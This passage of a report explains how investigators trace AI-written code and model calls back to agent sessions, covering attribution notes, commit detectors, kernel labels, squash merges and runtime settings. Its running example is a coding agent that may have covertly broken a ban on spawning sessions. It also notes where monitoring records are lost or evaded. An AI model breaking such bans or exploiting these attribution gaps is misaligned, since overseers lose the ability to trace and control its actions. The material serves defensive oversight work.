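Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, traces lines of code to the agent sessions that wrote them. After each edit or shell command, a supported agent calls the extension, which records the lines that changed. When someone commits, the extension attaches a Git note that maps line ranges to sessions and lists the model, the human author and a link to the full session. Newer versions link each line to the action that produced it. With such a note on Monday's commit, the investigator could go straight to the step in which the agent wrote the request.

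Git notes refer to commits by their identifiers, so any operation that rewrites a commit could leave its note behind. Git AI copies or merges notes after each operation it recognises, usually within a tenth of a second. The project lists some operations it doesn't cover, including `git filter-branch`, which rewrites a repository's history in bulk.

Git AI's published fixes show some of the ways recorded attribution fails. In June, Git AI (2026) reported that several teams had lost notes, or found them on the wrong commits, after squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that simultaneous updates caused some users' notes to disappear in repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour. It also reports that Copilot, Codex and Cursor each renamed their editing tools, after which Git AI silently stopped tracking some of their edits.

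The developers say they have fixed these faults, but records from before the fixes may still be wrong. A missing note could mean either that a person wrote the code or that the agent had updated that week.

Albu and colleagues' tool, Tracybot, handles later edits more directly by keeping a history for each line. An investigator who clicked on the renamed line could see any earlier agent conversations that had changed it. A small human edit leaves the agent's attribution in place if the old and new versions are similar enough, by default a score above 0.75 on the text-similarity measure BLEU. In the evaluation, 24 survey participants judged screenshots of five cases, and in four of them more than 83 per cent agreed with the attribution shown. The evaluation did not test whether the attributions were accurate.

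Tracybot also stores the prompts and replies behind a change, which can help check the instruction claim. They might show that a manager had asked for the summary. But for Claude Code and Codex, it keeps only the prompt that changed the code and at most five earlier ones. If someone stated the spawn ban at the start of a long session, the stored prompts might not include it, so the investigator should still obtain the full transcript.

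Kainan and Hershman propose a signed version of the link between a commit and its agent sessions. When someone commits, software around the agent would sign a statement that names the commit and lists the location and digest of each session log behind it. The logs would be stored where the agent could not change them. A log can also name the parent session, which would be direct evidence that an agent had broken a ban on starting other sessions.

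The signature would not prevent someone from deleting the statement, so the design has a checkpoint before deployment that rejects commits without a statement. This is a sound way to handle missing records because it exposes the gap before the code runs. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but don't report results from using it.

### Commits with no recorded author

If no record exists, the remaining option is to judge from the commit itself whether an agent wrote it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues tested this in October in *Agent or Human?* (2026), using 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public repositories. They used signatures to label commits by five agents, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to tell agent commits from human ones in repositories the detectors had not seen.

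The best detector reached a ROC AUC of 0.859 on the full test set. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 would be chance. But agents made only 5.9 per cent of the commits, and at the chosen threshold the detector's precision was 0.332, so only about one in three flagged commits was an agent's. It found 49.7 per cent of the agent commits. At these rates, for every 1,000 commits the detector would flag about 88, of which about 29 would be by agents, and it would miss about 30 other agent commits.

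| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Human commits | 59 | 882 | 941 |

A flag's usefulness is easiest to see in odds, the probability that an agent wrote the commit divided by the probability that a person did.

Before the flag: 0.059/0.941 ≈ 0.063.

After the flag: 0.332/0.668 ≈ 0.50.

A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an agent wrote the commit by about eight, but those odds start so low that a person is still twice as likely to have written it.

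The starting odds differ between organisations. Kainan and Hershman quote Google's chief executive, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code. If agents also wrote 75 per cent of its commits and the detector worked equally well there, a flag would raise the probability that an agent wrote a commit from 75 to 96 per cent. An unflagged commit would still have a 62 per cent chance of being an agent's. An investigator there could presume that an agent was involved, and the harder problem would be finding the session.

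The detector may not work as well elsewhere, because it relies mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In the typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared only commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600.

Detection also transferred poorly to unfamiliar agents. When the training data contained no commits from Claude Code, the same kind of detector scored 0.524 on them, close to chance. A simpler detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August, without any retraining. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that this happened because the number of commits containing the standard text from Copilot's squash merges changed.

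Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because the study counted any commit without a recognised AI signature as human. The true precision could therefore be somewhat higher than 0.332. However, the study removed signatures from commits that had them, and its results may not apply to agents that never signed, whose commits may look different.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that such scores can help decide which commits to review first but can't replace recorded authorship. This holds for the running example too, because the investigator has already found Monday's commit by tracing the line, and a score can't identify the session. Scores are more useful before an incident, when a team with thousands of unsigned commits is deciding where to look for undisclosed model calls.

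### Labels that follow a file

Another approach is to label files as the agent writes them and track what happens to them later. *AgentSight*, the kernel-level monitor that can record a program's encrypted requests, links actions to an agent by following the processes the agent starts and by matching events close together in time. This would miss a script that a scheduler runs hours later, because the scheduler is not one of those processes and the delay is longer than the matching period.

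In October, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool that addresses this. It also works inside the operating system's kernel.

1. When the agent sends a prompt to its model, AgentLoupe gives that exchange a numbered label and attaches it to the agent's process.
2. Any process that the agent starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label against the file's inode, the operating system's internal record of that file.
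4. When another process later opens or runs the file, it receives the label, even if it has no connection to the agent's process.

If the report job ran on the same machine as the agent, the process that called the model at 02:09 would carry a label leading back to the exchange in which the agent wrote the script. This is more precise than identifying the session, which may contain hundreds of exchanges.

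Bao and colleagues timed three Claude Code tasks, averaging five runs of each, and found that they took 4.5 to 8 per cent longer with AgentLoupe. They also tested the tracing in two case studies, one of delayed scheduled execution and one in which a file from one session influenced a later, independent session. In both, AgentLoupe linked the later activity to the exchange that had caused it.

Two successes show that the method can work, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity. Spreading is a particular risk on a busy machine, where a backup program that opens nearly every file, for example, might collect labels from all of them. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and by letting users exclude noisy paths or set labels to expire, though a one-week expiry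 would lose the link to a monthly job. The comparison with *AgentSight* is also based on its design, since the paper leaves a side-by-side test of such cases to future work.

The labels almost certainly don't survive a `git push`, because they are held in the memory of one machine's kernel, while Git sends file contents and commit history. When the pipeline's machine fetches the repository at 02:07, it creates new files with new inodes, and its kernel has no record of the label. Installing AgentLoupe on both machines would produce two separate sets of labels. The tool also passes labels through network connections, but it stores them in the sending machine's own records, not in the transmitted data. In the running example, AgentLoupe could therefore trace the code only until Monday, when the agent pushed its commit.

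An organisation could connect a script to its label through the identifier that Git computes from a file's contents, which is the same on every machine. If a monitor on the agent's machine saved the label with this identifier, an investigator could compute the identifier of the script that ran on Tuesday and look up the label. The match would fail once anyone edited the file, but the investigator could also try the identifiers of earlier versions in the repository's history.

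### Squash merges

A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit on the main branch. Suppose Monday's pull request contained three commits by the agent and one by a reviewer who corrected a heading. After a squash merge, `git blame` shows all their changes as one commit. According to the LLVM discussion, GitHub lists the account that opened the pull request as that commit's author. If the agent opened it from a developer's account, the developer appears to have written everything, including the reviewer's correction.

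The new commit also has a new identifier, so an Agent Trace record for one of the original commits no longer matches anything on the main branch. Git also assigns a new identifier when someone amends or rebases a commit, but Cursor notes that Jujutsu, another version control system, has change identifiers that stay the same.

The investigator can usually recover the trail through the pull request. GitHub normally puts the pull request's number in the title of the squashed commit, and the pull request still lists the original commits. The investigator can find which of the four added the model call, then look for a record under that commit's identifier. An organisation that uses squash merges should make sure its attribution tool also handles merges made on GitHub's website, because those happen on GitHub's servers, where the tool isn't installed.

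### Dependency updates

When a library makes the call, the code that makes it is outside the organisation's repository. In the earlier example of the charting library that used a model to write captions, the relevant line is the library's version number in the lock file, which lists the exact version of every library a project uses.

`git blame` is especially unreliable for lock files because they change often. Suppose Monday's commit moved the library from version 4.1 to 4.2, which introduced the captions, and an automated update moved it to 4.3 on Wednesday. `git blame` would show Wednesday's update for the library's version line. The investigator has to test each version to find the first that calls a model, and then find the commit that adopted it.

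Tools usually generate lock files, so an agent may have changed this one by running a command. Whether an attribution record covers the change depends on how the attribution tool treats generated files. Agent Trace doesn't specify this, while Git AI attributes generated files to the session and the command.

If the pipeline fetched the new version automatically, without a commit, its log may list the packages it installed that night. A production image's provenance may also list the packages the build fetched, although that list can be incomplete. Comparing the last run without a model call to the first run with one should show which package changed. The investigator can then trace the call through the library's own history, where the author is someone outside the organisation who was never subject to its spawn ban.

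### Prompts and settings loaded at run time

The trace is hardest to complete when the change that caused the call never enters a repository. Suppose the agent's commit on Monday adds the summary function but leaves it switched off, and the script checks a settings service each night to see whether the function is on. Someone turns it on through the service's web page on Thursday afternoon, and the first call happens early on Friday. The deployed commit may be the same as it was the night before, so comparing code versions wouldn't show the cause. Building the script from signed, fully documented sources wouldn't help either, because provenance covers the build and not what the script reads afterwards.

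If the first call doesn't follow a new deployment, the investigator should check the settings service's change history for who turned the switch on and when. The call required both Monday's commit and Thursday's change. If someone in the organisation turned the switch on knowing what it did, covert use by the agent is less likely. If an agent session changed the setting through the service's API, the investigator can match the account and time in the change history to that session without needing a commit.

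When a program loads its prompts at run time, the purpose of an already approved call can change without a new commit. For example, someone could replace a prompt for a summary with one that tells the model to choose the program's next action. If the existing code already acted on the model's replies, this change would turn the program into an agent.

The pipeline can record what each run loaded by saving a hash of every prompt and setting at the start of the job, next to the deployed commit. If the settings service also keeps earlier versions, an investigator can reconstruct Friday's run with the values it used. If the service keeps only current values and nobody saved the old ones, rerunning the same commit may not reproduce the call, and the commit claim has to remain unknown.
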